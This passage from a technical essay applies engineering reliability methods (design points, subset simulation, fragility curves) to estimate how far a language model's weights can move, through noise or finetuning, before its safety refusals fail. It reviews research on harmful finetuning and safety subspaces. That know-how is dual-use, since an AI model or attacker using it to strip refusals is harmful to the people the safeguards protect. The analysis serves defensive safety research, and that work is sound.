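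So even a flat boundary produces a large gap between the distance to failure and the length of harmless noise.

### The design point in many dimensions

Structural engineers encountered the same geometry when they began to analyze problems with hundreds or thousands of uncertain inputs. Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, warned that methods that work well in few dimensions can become impractical in many, although some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation remain practical. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, questioned how meaningful the design point is in strongly nonlinear problems.

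Part of Katafygiotis and Zuev's argument concerns importance sampling, a technique for estimating small failure probabilities. An engineer draws samples around the design point instead of the expected state, where failures are rare, and then corrects for the change. But with 10,000 dimensions and a β of 4, samples centered on the design point typically land about 100 units away from it. This does no harm if the boundary is flat, because half of the samples still fall on the failed side. If the boundary curves strongly, the samples can miss the failures that contribute most to the probability. Katafygiotis and Zuev concluded that choosing a suitable fixed sampling distribution is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems of high dimension.

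*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports the name "Important Ring" for the thin shell that holds nearly all the probability. Failure regions contribute noticeably to the failure probability only if they extend into this shell, and the design point usually lies much closer to the origin than the shell does. However, *Implications of high-dimensional geometry* states that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems. Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025), in *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures*, still describe the design point and its surroundings as less relevant in such problems.

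These views are compatible because FORM is exact for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, so its errors come only from curvature in the boundary.

Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, give the rule for convex failure sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex failure set lies within the half-space that FORM uses to approximate it, so FORM can only overstate its probability. If the safe set is convex instead, the failure set contains the whole half-space, so FORM can only understate the probability.

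Both errors can be very large in weight space. The table compares three hypothetical failure sets for a model with 7 billion weights and noise of σ = 0.003.

| The model fails if it moves | β | FORM's failure probability | Actual failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| more than 0.003 units along one direction | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| more than 0.0003 units along each of 100 perpendicular directions | 1 | 16% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
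| more than 200 units in any direction | 67,000 | practically 0 | practically 100% |

The failure set with 100 conditions is as close to the released weights as the half-space is, but a noisy copy almost never meets all 100 conditions. The failure set outside the ball is far from the released weights by ordinary standards, yet nearly every noisy copy lands in it because the noise is 251 units long.

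For any distance to failure between zero and about 251 units, the share of noisy copies that fail could therefore be almost anything from 0% to 100%. Likewise, if 10% of copies fail, the nearest failure could be right next to the released weights or about 251 units away. Relating the two measures requires some knowledge of the boundary's shape.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest a safe region that is wide in most directions but much narrower in a few. Neither convexity rule would apply to such a region. The averaged score would be high and β low, and the generalized index would depend heavily on σ. The index would be large while the noisy copies stayed inside the region and negative once most of them fell outside.

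### How badly the failed copies fail

An averaged ASR reflects how unsafe the failed copies are, which β leaves out. β measures the distance to the design point, where the model has only just crossed the threshold. Beyond that point, one of two models with the same β could answer slightly too many harmful prompts while the other answers them all.

Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, propose two additions to the reliability index that would distinguish such cases. One is the mean failure point, which represents a typical failure instead of the nearest one. To find it, one averages the limit state function g over all failures, takes the surface where g equals that average, and finds the central point of the probability distribution on that surface. This is difficult to compute, so they suggest approximating it with the point on the surface nearest the origin. For a flat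 boundary, the mean failure point lies in the same direction as the design point but farther out, at a distance of φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the origin, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. With a β of 3.49, the distance is 3.74.

The buffered reliability index also accounts for the severity of failures. The calculation starts with the failures and adds the least safe surviving cases until the group's average g is zero. The group's probability is the buffered failure probability, and applying −Φ⁻¹ to it gives the index. Balancing more severe failures takes more safe cases, so the buffered probability rises and the index falls.

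The generalized and buffered indices could differ greatly for language models. Suppose the failure threshold is an ASR of 10% and g is the threshold minus the ASR, in percentage points. In each of two models, 1% of perturbed copies fail and the rest have an ASR of 0, so both models have a generalized index of 2.33. If the failed copies of the first model have an ASR of 15%, its buffered failure probability is 1.5% and its buffered index is 2.17. If the failed copies of the second have an ASR of 100%, its buffered failure probability is 10% and its buffered index is 1.28.

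The effect is much smaller in Broccardo and Royset's own example. They compare two structural parts with the same resistance but different load distributions, chosen to give both a failure probability of 0.000245 and a generalized index of 3.49. The part whose load has the heavier tail gets a buffered index of 3.194, and the other gets 3.208. They present both new quantities as supplements to the design point, which remains the best description of how a failure begins.

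Neither addition would help find a narrow failure region near the released weights. Both average over failures according to their probability, so a region that random noise almost never reaches barely affects them. They would be more informative if the distribution came from real finetuning jobs, where one could measure how unsafe each failed model had become.

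## Is the boundary between safe and unsafe weights smooth enough for reliability methods?

The boundary is mostly not smooth enough if the attack success rate (ASR) defines it. FORM follows the slope of the limit state function g to the nearest failure, so it needs g to have a usable slope. It also assumes that the boundary has a definite position and that one failure region dominates. Language models fit none of these three assumptions well. Replacing the ASR with a smooth substitute provides a usable slope, but it can put the boundary in the wrong place.

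### A flat region with nothing to follow

How smooth the weight space around a model looks depends on how one scores the model's responses. Chen and colleagues found their basins by grading whole answers as right or wrong. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on likelihoods instead, they got a smooth, continuous curve.

A model's probabilities can change without changing its answer. Suppose a model always writes the most probable token, and its response opens with a refusal token that has probability 0.9, while the most probable compliant token has 0.05. A weight change that shifts these to 0.6 and 0.3 lowers the log-probability of the refusal from −0.11 to −0.51, but the model still writes the same token. The safety verdict can change only once another token becomes more probable than the refusal token.

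Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect isn't the whole explanation. They asked nine noisy copies of the Qwen model for a strategy to hack a government database. All nine refused, even though the noise was strong enough to change the wording of their responses, and one copy offered cybersecurity advice instead.

The flat region also grows with model size. In a comparison of six Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had a smooth landscape with no real basin, while the larger models had wider and clearer basins. If this trend continues, a search guided by the ASR will have less slope to follow in larger models.

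The score falls steeply at the edge of a basin, but not all at once. The Qwen model's coding score starts at 0.88 and is still 0.74 at noise of 0.004 per weight. It then drops to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. A benchmark contains many problems, and the model starts failing them at different distances.

The search for the design point begins in the middle of the flat region, and its first step has length g/‖∇g‖. Suppose the failure threshold is 10%, the model starts with an ASR of zero, and the boundary is 4 units away in standard normal space. Testing a copy 1 unit away on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an estimate of the slope in that direction. If no verdict changes, the estimated slope is zero and the step has no finite length. If one refusal becomes a harmful answer, the estimated slope is 0.19 percentage points per unit and the first step is 52 units long.

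The slope can also have the wrong sign. Peng and colleagues tested a Vicuna model without its system prompt and found that the released weights were less safe than slightly perturbed copies. In a search starting from those weights, safety would improve at first, even along a line that led to failure farther out.

### What a smooth stand-in changes

The log-probability of reference refusals, the stand-in for the ASR based on Springer and colleagues' work, has a slope everywhere. But the reliability index β depends on where the limit state function is zero. A stand-in's limit state function is generally zero at different points from the ASR's, so it can give a different β.

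In the following invented example, one direction in weight space changes how the model words its refusals, and another makes it comply.

| Distance at which | Rewording direction | Compliance direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the stand-in reaches zero | 1 | 4 |
| the ASR reaches the failure threshold | 6 | 3 |

A search on the stand-in returns a distance of 1 along the rewording direction, but the nearest real failure is at a distance of 3 along the other direction. Measuring the ASR at the reported design point would show that the result is wrong, but not where the real boundary is.

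Both kinds of mismatch are plausible. The nine reworded refusals show that a model can move away from its usual text and stay safe. A model can also stay close to its usual text and become unsafe, because a response often depends on its first few tokens. Chen and colleagues saw a model finetuned on harmful AdvBench examples quickly learn to begin with "Sure, here is". A log-probability averaged over a long refusal might barely change when this happens, since each later token of the refusal is still probable given the earlier ones.

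A better stand-in might compare the probabilities of opening with a refusal and opening with compliance. It would still depend on which openings one lists, and it would give a misleading score for a model that begins politely and then refuses.

Averaging the pass-or-fail score over Gaussian noise also produces a smooth function. A small change in the weights only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the average can't jump. Its slope is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. If the boundary is flat, half of the noisy copies fail when the original weights are exactly on it, so the 50% level of the average coincides with the boundary. But a failure region much narrower than the noise barely changes the average, so the search would miss it.

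### From a line to a band

FORM treats the boundary as a surface with no thickness, but tests can locate it only roughly. With 80 prompts, the ASR moves in steps of 1.25 percentage points. If the failure threshold is 10%, a model with 8 harmful answers passes and a model with 9 fails.

Defining failure by those 80 prompts alone would make the boundary exact but somewhat arbitrary. If the prompts represent a larger population of harmful requests, sampling error matters. For a model with a true ASR of 10%, the standard error is 3.4 points with 80 prompts and 1.3 points with 520. With 80 prompts, the model could easily score anywhere from 4% to 16%.

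Peng and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompts can affect ASR. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 had an ASR of 5.0% on the first 80 AdvBench prompts and 2.5% on all 520. They also tested six models finetuned only on harmful examples, and all six had a higher ASR on the 80 prompts than on the full set, by 1.1 to 5.8 points.

Graders can also misclassify responses. When Peng and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B the chat version's prompt format, it sometimes repeated the system prompt. Their keyword search counted these repetitions as refusals, so a model with no safety training had an attack success rate below 100%.

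If a grader misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

measured ASR = (1 − m) × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR).

If the grader misses 10% of successful attacks (m = 10%) and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones (f = 5%), a measured ASR of 10% corresponds to a true ASR of 5.9%. With the same miss rate and no false alarms, it corresponds to 11.1%. Changing the grader can therefore move the whole boundary, even if every weight stays the same.

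Dividing an error in the ASR by the slope converts it into an error in distance. If the ASR rises by 50 points per unit of distance near the boundary, a standard error of 3.4 points makes the boundary's position uncertain by about 0.07 units. If it rises by 5 points per unit, the uncertainty is 0.7 units. So although a steep boundary is bad for a gradient search, even a noisy test can locate it.

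Measurement noise in the limit state function also makes simulation methods overestimate the probability of failure, according to *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024). When failure is rare, more of the probability lies just on the safe side of the boundary than just on the failure side, so noise makes more safe cases look like failures than failures look safe. For a flat boundary, if the noise in its position has a standard deviation of s, the apparent failure probability is Φ(−β/√(1 + s²)). With a β of 3, an s of 0.5 raises it from 0.0013 to 0.0037.

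### Fragility curves

When a test can return different verdicts for the same weights, no single surface separates safe weights from unsafe ones. *AL-SPCE* (2025), which studies engineering models with random outputs, instead uses the probability of failure at each input. For a language model that samples its responses, this would be the probability that a given set of weights fails the test. Averaging it over the distribution of weights gives the overall failure probability.

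Earthquake engineers use a simpler summary, the fragility curve. *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017) defines it as the probability that a structure fails at a given intensity of ground motion. Failure can mean that the structure's sideways displacement exceeds a set fraction of its height. According to *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves* (2023), engineers introduced these curves in the 1980s to study earthquake risk at nuclear facilities, in a form that works when tests are few and results are only pass or fail.

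For a language model, distance in weight space could replace earthquake intensity. *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (2014) gives the usual lognormal formula, which in this setting becomes

F(r) = Φ((ln r − ln r₅₀)/ζ),

where F(r) is the probability of failure at distance r, r₅₀ is the distance at which half of the models fail, and ζ sets how gradual the rise is. To fit the curve, one tests models at various distances, records 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and chooses the r₅₀ and ζ that make those results most probable.

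If r₅₀ is 2 and ζ is 0.4, about 4% of models fail at a distance of 1, half at 2 and 84% at 3. Someone who tolerates a 10% chance of failure could use a margin of 1.2, the distance at which 10% of models fail. As ζ approaches zero, the failure curve turns into a step and the boundary becomes a sphere.

Measurement noise and real differences between directions both make the curve more gradual. Testing the same weights several times with different prompts and graders would show how much of this effect comes from noise.

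A fragility curve also needs a good measure of intensity. A curve based on distance alone would miss failures like the one in Lu and colleagues' experiment, where the weights moved no farther from their starting point. Each curve would have to state the kind of movement it covers, such as random noise or one epoch of finetuning on customer data.

### More than one way to fail

A model can start to help with cyberattacks while it still refuses to write hate speech. An overall attack success rate (ASR) can hide this. If a test has equal numbers of prompts in 11 categories, a model that complies with every prompt in one category and refuses all the others has an ASR of 9.1%, which is below a 10% safety threshold.

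To prevent this, one could give each category its own limit state function and count the model as failed if any category fails. Engineers call this a series system, and the 13-bar truss is an example. The limit state function is

g = min(g₁, g₂, …, g₁₁).

Suppose each category has a flat boundary with a β of 3. If all the categories fail together, the failure probability is 0.0013, the same as for one category. If they fail independently, it is 0.0147, and the generalized reliability index falls from 3 to 2.18, but FORM still gives a β of 3.

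The answer depends on how much the failure regions overlap. For two flat boundaries, the correlation between the failure modes is the cosine of the angle between the directions to their design points. Refusal could depend on a few shared directions, and the categories would then tend to fail together. One could check this by computing a separate design point for each category and comparing the directions.

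Taking the minimum also makes the slope of g change abruptly wherever two categories are equally close to failure, and a gradient search can jump back and forth between the two. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) notes that active-learning methods, which use earlier results to choose the next test point, have mostly been developed for problems with a single limit state.

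Loss of general ability is another failure mode, and how it enters g depends on who is asking. A company that needs a safe and useful model has failed if it loses either property, so ability is one more term in the minimum. If C is the model's score on an ability test and k is the lowest useful score, the limit state function for an attacker is

g = max(τ − ASR, k − C).

This is positive if the model still refuses or no longer works, and negative only if it is harmful and capable.

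The distinction matters for measurements based on random noise. In Chen and colleagues' plots for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic language ability, so noise strong enough to remove refusal also tends to damage these models in general. In their Mistral model, safety failed at much lower noise levels than basic ability.

Harmful training can damage safety much more selectively than random changes to the weights do. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights toward a model finetuned on AdvBench's harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Similarly, the safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from a dataset of code with hidden security flaws than along the gradient from secure code, but the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide. A safety score averaged over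 randomly perturbed copies may therefore reflect a general breakdown more than the selective loss of refusal that an attacker wants.

### Counting failures

Engineers also face models that return only "safe" or "failed", or whose output jumps. Monte Carlo simulation still works in these cases, because it only counts failures. The relative standard error of an estimated failure probability p from N samples is

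√((1 − p)/(Np)).

For a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 10%, the number of samples N is about 100,000. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, so N is the same for two weights as for 7 billion.

Testing 100,000 perturbed models on 80 prompts each produces 8 million responses. If perturbing and testing each model took 10 seconds, the job would occupy one GPU for about 12 days, which is a lot of compute but feasible. An averaged safety score needs far fewer responses because each perturbed model can answer a single random prompt, whereas deciding whether a model has crossed the failure threshold requires its answers to all 80.

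Finetuning jobs cost much more than noisy copies, but their failures may not be rare. If half the jobs in a population break refusal, 100 jobs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%. If a company runs 40 jobs and none fails, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 7%. It would need far more jobs to show that the probability is below one in a thousand.

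### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) presents it as a method that needs only a system's inputs and outputs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 random samples and compute g for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest g, and set the first threshold at the highest value among them.
3. Starting from the samples kept, take random steps to generate new samples whose g is below that threshold.
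4. Repeat with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 takes three stages, each with a probability of about one in ten. With roughly 3,000 samples, the relative error is at best about 16%, compared with 58% for plain Monte Carlo. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that if the thresholds are too far apart, each stage becomes a rare-event problem of its own, and if they are too close together, there are too many stages.

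The method needs g to show which safe samples are closest to failure, and g can't do this in a flat basin. If 950 of 1,000 noisy copies have an ASR of zero and the procedure keeps the worst 100, it has to pick 50 of them from the 950 tied copies. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub) presents a version for discontinuous limit states, which the standard version handles poorly. The new version addresses jumps, but no algorithm can use the scores to rank copies that all have the same score.

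The method can also go wrong when g is smooth. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung gives an example with two failure regions on opposite sides of the origin. Let s be the signed distance from the origin along the line that joins them. On that line, the limit state function is the smaller of 0.6 − 0.1s and 5 + s. The nearest failure is at s = −5, but near the origin g falls only as s increases. In Breitung's test, subset simulation followed this slope to the failure at s = 6. Breitung's second-order formula gives the region it missed a probability several hundred times that of the region it found.

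A language model could have the same geometry. Its refusals might weaken slowly as the weights move in one direction, but in another direction they might stay intact and then collapse suddenly at a shorter distance.

The result can also depend on how one writes g. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) describes a system that fails when u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. With linear functions, subset simulation estimates the failure probability as 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is about right. Breitung reports that replacing the second function with an S-shaped one that is zero at the same point reduced the estimate to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

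The printed formula shouldn't have this effect, because the S-shaped function is the smaller of the two near the origin and would lead the search toward the nearer failure. But multiplying that function by 20 would make most runs miss the nearer failure without changing the boundary, so the objection holds. Two proxies for refusal could therefore share a boundary and still give different failure probabilities.

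Another of Breitung's examples has four equally near design points. Subset simulation found all four in only 9 of 50 runs. It found three in 29 runs, two in 11 and one in a single run. When a run misses a failure region, nothing in its output shows this.

As a remedy, Breitung proposes searching a series of nested spheres around the origin. The method searches each sphere from many starting points for the lowest g, then enlarges the sphere until that lowest value reaches zero. Chen and colleagues' search for a worst-case direction does something similar at one fixed distance. Repeating it at much smaller distances would give a better estimate of how close failure is, although a search in billions of dimensions could still miss the lowest point.

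### Lines, rays and triangles

Line sampling starts from a direction that probably leads to failure. One draws random points on the plane through the origin perpendicular to that direction, then moves from each point along the direction until the system fails. If failure begins at distances c₁, c₂ and so on from the plane, the estimated failure probability is the average of Φ(−cᵢ). For example, distances of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 give an estimate of about 0.0015.

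*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) lists line sampling among the methods that use the numerical values of g to guide their search. These values mainly help in choosing the direction of the lines. After that, pass-or-fail results are enough to locate where each line crosses the boundary, by repeatedly halving an interval with one safe end and one failed end. With eight halvings per line, 100 lines take about 800 model tests. The method suits a steep edge, but if the chosen direction is wrong, many lines may never reach a failure.

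Directional sampling instead sends rays out from the origin, much as VISAGE does. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) notes that covering a high-dimensional sphere takes a large number of rays, many of which may point toward safe regions; VISAGE has the same problem.

In *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, Miroslav Vořechovský presents a method designed for pass-or-fail results. It predicts the state of untested points from their distances to tested ones. It then picks the next test point to classify as much of the remaining probability as possible, which balances exploring untested regions with refining the known boundary. Because the method never uses the size of g, a flat basin doesn't distort its predictions.

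The 2023 successor by Gerasimov and Vořechovský connects the tested points into simplices, the equivalents of triangles in higher dimensions. If all the corners of a simplex are safe, the method counts its interior as safe. If some corners are safe and others are unsafe, the boundary must pass through the simplex. The method can miss a small failure region that lies entirely inside a simplex with safe corners. It works best in eight dimensions or fewer. A simplex has one more corner than the space has dimensions, so for a model with 7 billion weights, building a single simplex would require testing more than 7 billion models.

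Gradient-based sampling goes somewhat further. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2020), in *Hamiltonian MCMC Methods for Estimating Rare Events Probabilities in High-Dimensional Problems*, use the slope of g to move samples toward failures efficiently. They call a problem high-dimensional if it has about a hundred variables or more. Backpropagation can compute the slope of a stand-in for refusal, but nobody appears to have tried the method on billions of weights.

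### Which methods could work on a language model

The best method depends on the quantity being estimated. Plain Monte Carlo is the safest option for estimating the share of noisy copies that fail, because it works despite jumps, grader noise and any number of failure modes. To estimate the share of finetuning jobs that fail, counting failures among real jobs is better than extrapolating from a slope, at least while failures are common.

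The most promising way to estimate the distance to the nearest failure seems to be to search with a smooth stand-in for ASR and then measure ASR itself. One would choose a few directions in weight space, search them with the stand-in from several starting points, and discard its estimate of the distance. Along each direction found, one would measure the actual ASR at evenly spaced points and halve the first interval in which it crosses the failure threshold. Ten tests with 520 prompts each take 5,200 responses, about as many as one VISAGE score.

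The result would still be an upper bound on the distance. If the subspace has eight directions or fewer, Gerasimov and Vořechovský's method could check it for failures that the stand-in missed. Repeating the final measurements with a second grader and a different list of prompts would show how thick the boundary is.

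## Does finetuning move weights like random noise?

Finetuning follows the gradient of a training loss, so its direction depends on the data and changes as the weights move. This differs from VISAGE and the sigma-basin, which test a model by moving its weights in random directions, and from a reliability index, which is based on the shortest path to failure.

### Safety along three finetuning directions

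Chen and colleagues took three finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested models along the straight line from the original weights toward each one. They rescaled the three directions to the length of the random noise directions so that the two sets of results could be compared.

The first line led to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the official later version, which the paper uses as an example of training on data similar to the original. Its curve looked much like the one for random noise. The second led to a model trained for one epoch on Alpaca, where the basin was narrower and had a steeper edge. The third led to the model finetuned for ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, where only safety collapsed quickly, as described earlier.

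Chen and colleagues argue that benign finetuning does at most as much damage as random noise, since training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than noise does. But they count training as benign only if its data resembles the original training data. They put Alpaca in a separate category, and the narrower basin in that direction shows that the limit doesn't apply to it. Customers who finetune an open model rarely have data like the developer's. Training a model to answer ordinary instructions better also does nothing specific to preserve its refusals.

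The curves mostly cover points in weight space that finetuning never reached. The first point after the origin is probably about 42 units away, as in the worst-case plot. That is 13 times as far from the origin as the Alpaca model, even if its update was the longer of the two measured, and almost 600 times as far as the AdvBench model. Only the model at the end of the first line, 152 units away, lies well inside the plotted range.

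### The dispute over safety directions

If refusal depended on a few known directions in weight space, one could predict how finetuning would affect it from how far the weights move along those directions. Two groups have looked for such directions in the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model, the version before instruction and safety training.

*AsFT* calls this difference the alignment direction. The paper compares how far the weights can move along it with how far they can move toward a model finetuned on harmful data before safety fails:

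| Tolerated movement | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Along the harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

The harmful direction was nearly orthogonal (at a right angle) to the alignment direction. *AsFT* therefore adds a penalty to the finetuning loss, proportional to the squared length of the update's component orthogonal to the alignment direction. In one test, the researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 news articles to classify and 100 harmful examples. The penalty reduced unsafe responses from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy on news at 84.3%.

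The difference in tolerance is large, but orthogonality doesn't explain it. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction too, and Peng and colleagues found a wide safety basin in random directions.

The paper concludes that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to the alignment direction because their cosine with it averages 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. However, independent noise on billions of weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. By that standard, the harmful updates are closer to the alignment direction than expected by chance.

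A cosine of 0.0006 also means that the alignment direction accounts for less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length. The penalty therefore covers nearly the whole update and should act much like a simple penalty on distance from the starting weights. The control experiment penalized only movement along the alignment direction. It didn't reduce harm, which is unsurprising because it penalized almost none of the update. A better control would be a plain distance penalty of the same strength.

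This criticism assumes that the alignment direction is a single line, as the paper describes it. If the printed formula were applied to whole weight matrices, it would project onto the space spanned by a matrix's columns. For a square matrix of full rank, the projection would leave nothing to penalize.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whole groups of directions in five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they ranked directions by how much alignment had changed the matrix along them. They did the same for base models they had finetuned only on safe responses. They then finetuned the models on math problems, on harmful examples, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data, and measured how much of each update lay in the top-ranked directions.

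Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates from harmful training were no more concentrated in the top directions than updates from math training, and that both had about the same share there as in randomly chosen directions. But movement in the top directions affected behavior more. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of the math improvement after math training, and more of the harm after harmful training, than keeping a random part of similar size.

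The results for the mixed data show how inconsistent the pattern is. The table compares the models before finetuning, after full finetuning, and with only the part of the update that lies in the top quarter of the alignment directions. Readers can calculate from the reported scores how much of each change that part preserves.

| Model | Share of math gain preserved | Share of harm increase preserved |
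| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 39% |

A safety subspace should preserve much more of the harm than of the math gain. That happens only in the largest model, where the math gain was so small (from 74% to 81%) that rounding matters. In the smallest model, the pattern is reversed.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates. In the aligned models, the math and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect the alignment and harmful updates to overlap most, because they push safety in opposite directions.

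The two papers' measurements hardly conflict. Both find that harmful updates don't lie mainly in the directions that alignment changed. They disagree about whether a defense can use those directions to block harm selectively. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that it can't, because removing the directions also reduces usefulness. In *AsFT*, by contrast, applying the penalty during finetuning on grade-school math reduced unsafe responses from 56.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8% to 26.0%.

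One likely reason for the difference is that Ponkshe and colleagues cut parts out of an update after training had finished, whereas the *AsFT* penalty acts during training, when the model can still find another way to learn the task. If the penalty mainly keeps updates small, both results can be right, and neither requires a separate safety direction.

A third study, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of directions matters. The researchers finetuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B while freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal. Freezing 10% of them lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 53.8% to 34.0%, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4%. They then rewrote each weight matrix in new coordinates based on the signals that reach it when the model refuses harmful prompts. Freezing 10%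 of these coordinates lowered the rate to 14.7%.

Refusal seems to be spread over many individual weights but more concentrated in certain combinations of them. Ponkshe and colleagues might not have found those combinations because they ranked directions by how much training had changed the weights, and a direction can matter a great deal for refusal even if training hardly moved the weights along it. The same combinations may also serve other abilities, so concentration doesn't show that refusal is separate from those abilities.

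### How a path can bend toward failure

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why finetuning can damage safety even if it starts out in a harmless direction. They begin with the assumption behind an averaged score, that an update is a random direction of some length η. The average drop in the log-probability of safe responses is then about

η² × Tr(F) / (2n),

where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. Suppose that refusal depends equally on 1,000 directions out of 7 billion and on no others. A random update then does one seven-millionth of the damage of an equally long update that lies entirely within those 1,000 directions. If finetuning were random, it would almost never break refusal.

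Their explanation for why it does rests on three conditions:

1. Refusal is sensitive to only a small number of directions, the leading eigenvectors of F.
2. At the start, the finetuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions.
3. The finetuning loss is curved in such a way that the path bends toward them.

For the third condition, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the finetuning loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Training moves the weights with velocity −g, and the velocity itself changes at the rate Hg. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

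−t g + (t²/2) H g + a remainder of order t³.

The first term is a straight line, and the second is the bend. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term has no effect on safety. But Hg can still have a component in those directions, and the distance moved along them then grows as t². The drop in log-probability is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴. If γ is the length of the sensitive part of Hg, weighted by the square root of F, the drop is about γ²t⁴/8.

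An example with two weights shows the effect. Let x be a task direction and y a sensitive direction, and suppose the finetuning loss is −x − 0.1xy. Training starts at (0, 0), where the loss falls only along x. Once x has grown, the loss also falls along y, so the path turns toward y. Suppose also that the log-probability of refusal drops by 50y² and the model fails when the drop reaches 2.

| Training time | x | y | Drop in log-probability |
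| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.45 | 10.3 |

Doubling the training time from 1 to 2 multiplies the drop by 16. The model fails just before time 2, when it is about 2 units from the start. The nearest failure is only 0.2 units from the start, along y. A straight line in the initial training direction never reaches a failure.

If the gradient has a component in the sensitive directions from the start, safety declines sooner, because the distance moved in those directions grows with t and the drop in safety grows with t². The drop grows with t⁴ when the gradient initially has no such component, so the finetuning looks harmless at first.

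### What the fourth-power law assumes

The law describes an idealized training process. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is optimal for safety, meaning that its response probabilities exactly match the ideal distribution. In an appendix, they weaken this assumption to a quadratic lower bound on the safety loss near the starting weights.

The theory also requires the model's probabilities to have three continuous derivatives with respect to the weights, and the finetuning gradient to have two. Training must follow the gradient continuously, with no random batches and no optimizer such as Adam. Even then, the result holds only for the short time that the expansion is accurate. If the initial gradient has even a small sensitive component, the result doesn't cover the very start of training either, because the lower bound is negative there.

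The law concerns log-probability rather than the ASR. The ASR can stay flat while refusals become less probable, so a smooth t⁴ curve could look like a sudden failure in an ASR test.

Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage has the form (γ²/8)t⁴ − Ct³, where C is a constant from the approximation error. When t is small, the second term is larger, so the bound is negative exactly where the law should apply.

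The gap matters because the safe region can bend too. If the drop in the two-weight case is 50(y − x²/20)² instead of 50y², the Fisher matrix at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold, but the path now follows a curve along which refusal hardly changes. At time 2 the drop is 0.0002 instead of 2.01, and early in training it grows with the eighth power of time. A second version of the theorem lets the sensitive directions rotate, but requires them to rotate slowly compared with the bending of the path.

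The experiments tested parts of the theory but did not measure whether safety loss grows as t⁴ during training. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the steep decline among those is evidence for the first condition. They also measured how much finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions and compared that overlap with the harm that followed.

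Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that the second condition offers limited protection. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data, and finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The ASR rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Avoiding harmful gradients at the start helped, but most of the damage remained. We would expect this if paths bend, although a gradient can differ from a harmful one and still have a component in the sensitive directions.

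### Sensitivity changes during finetuning

In the bending argument, the sensitive directions are nearly fixed. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitivity changes. For each weight matrix in a Llama model, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safety prompts with refusals as the target responses, and used its largest eigenvalue as the measure of sensitivity.

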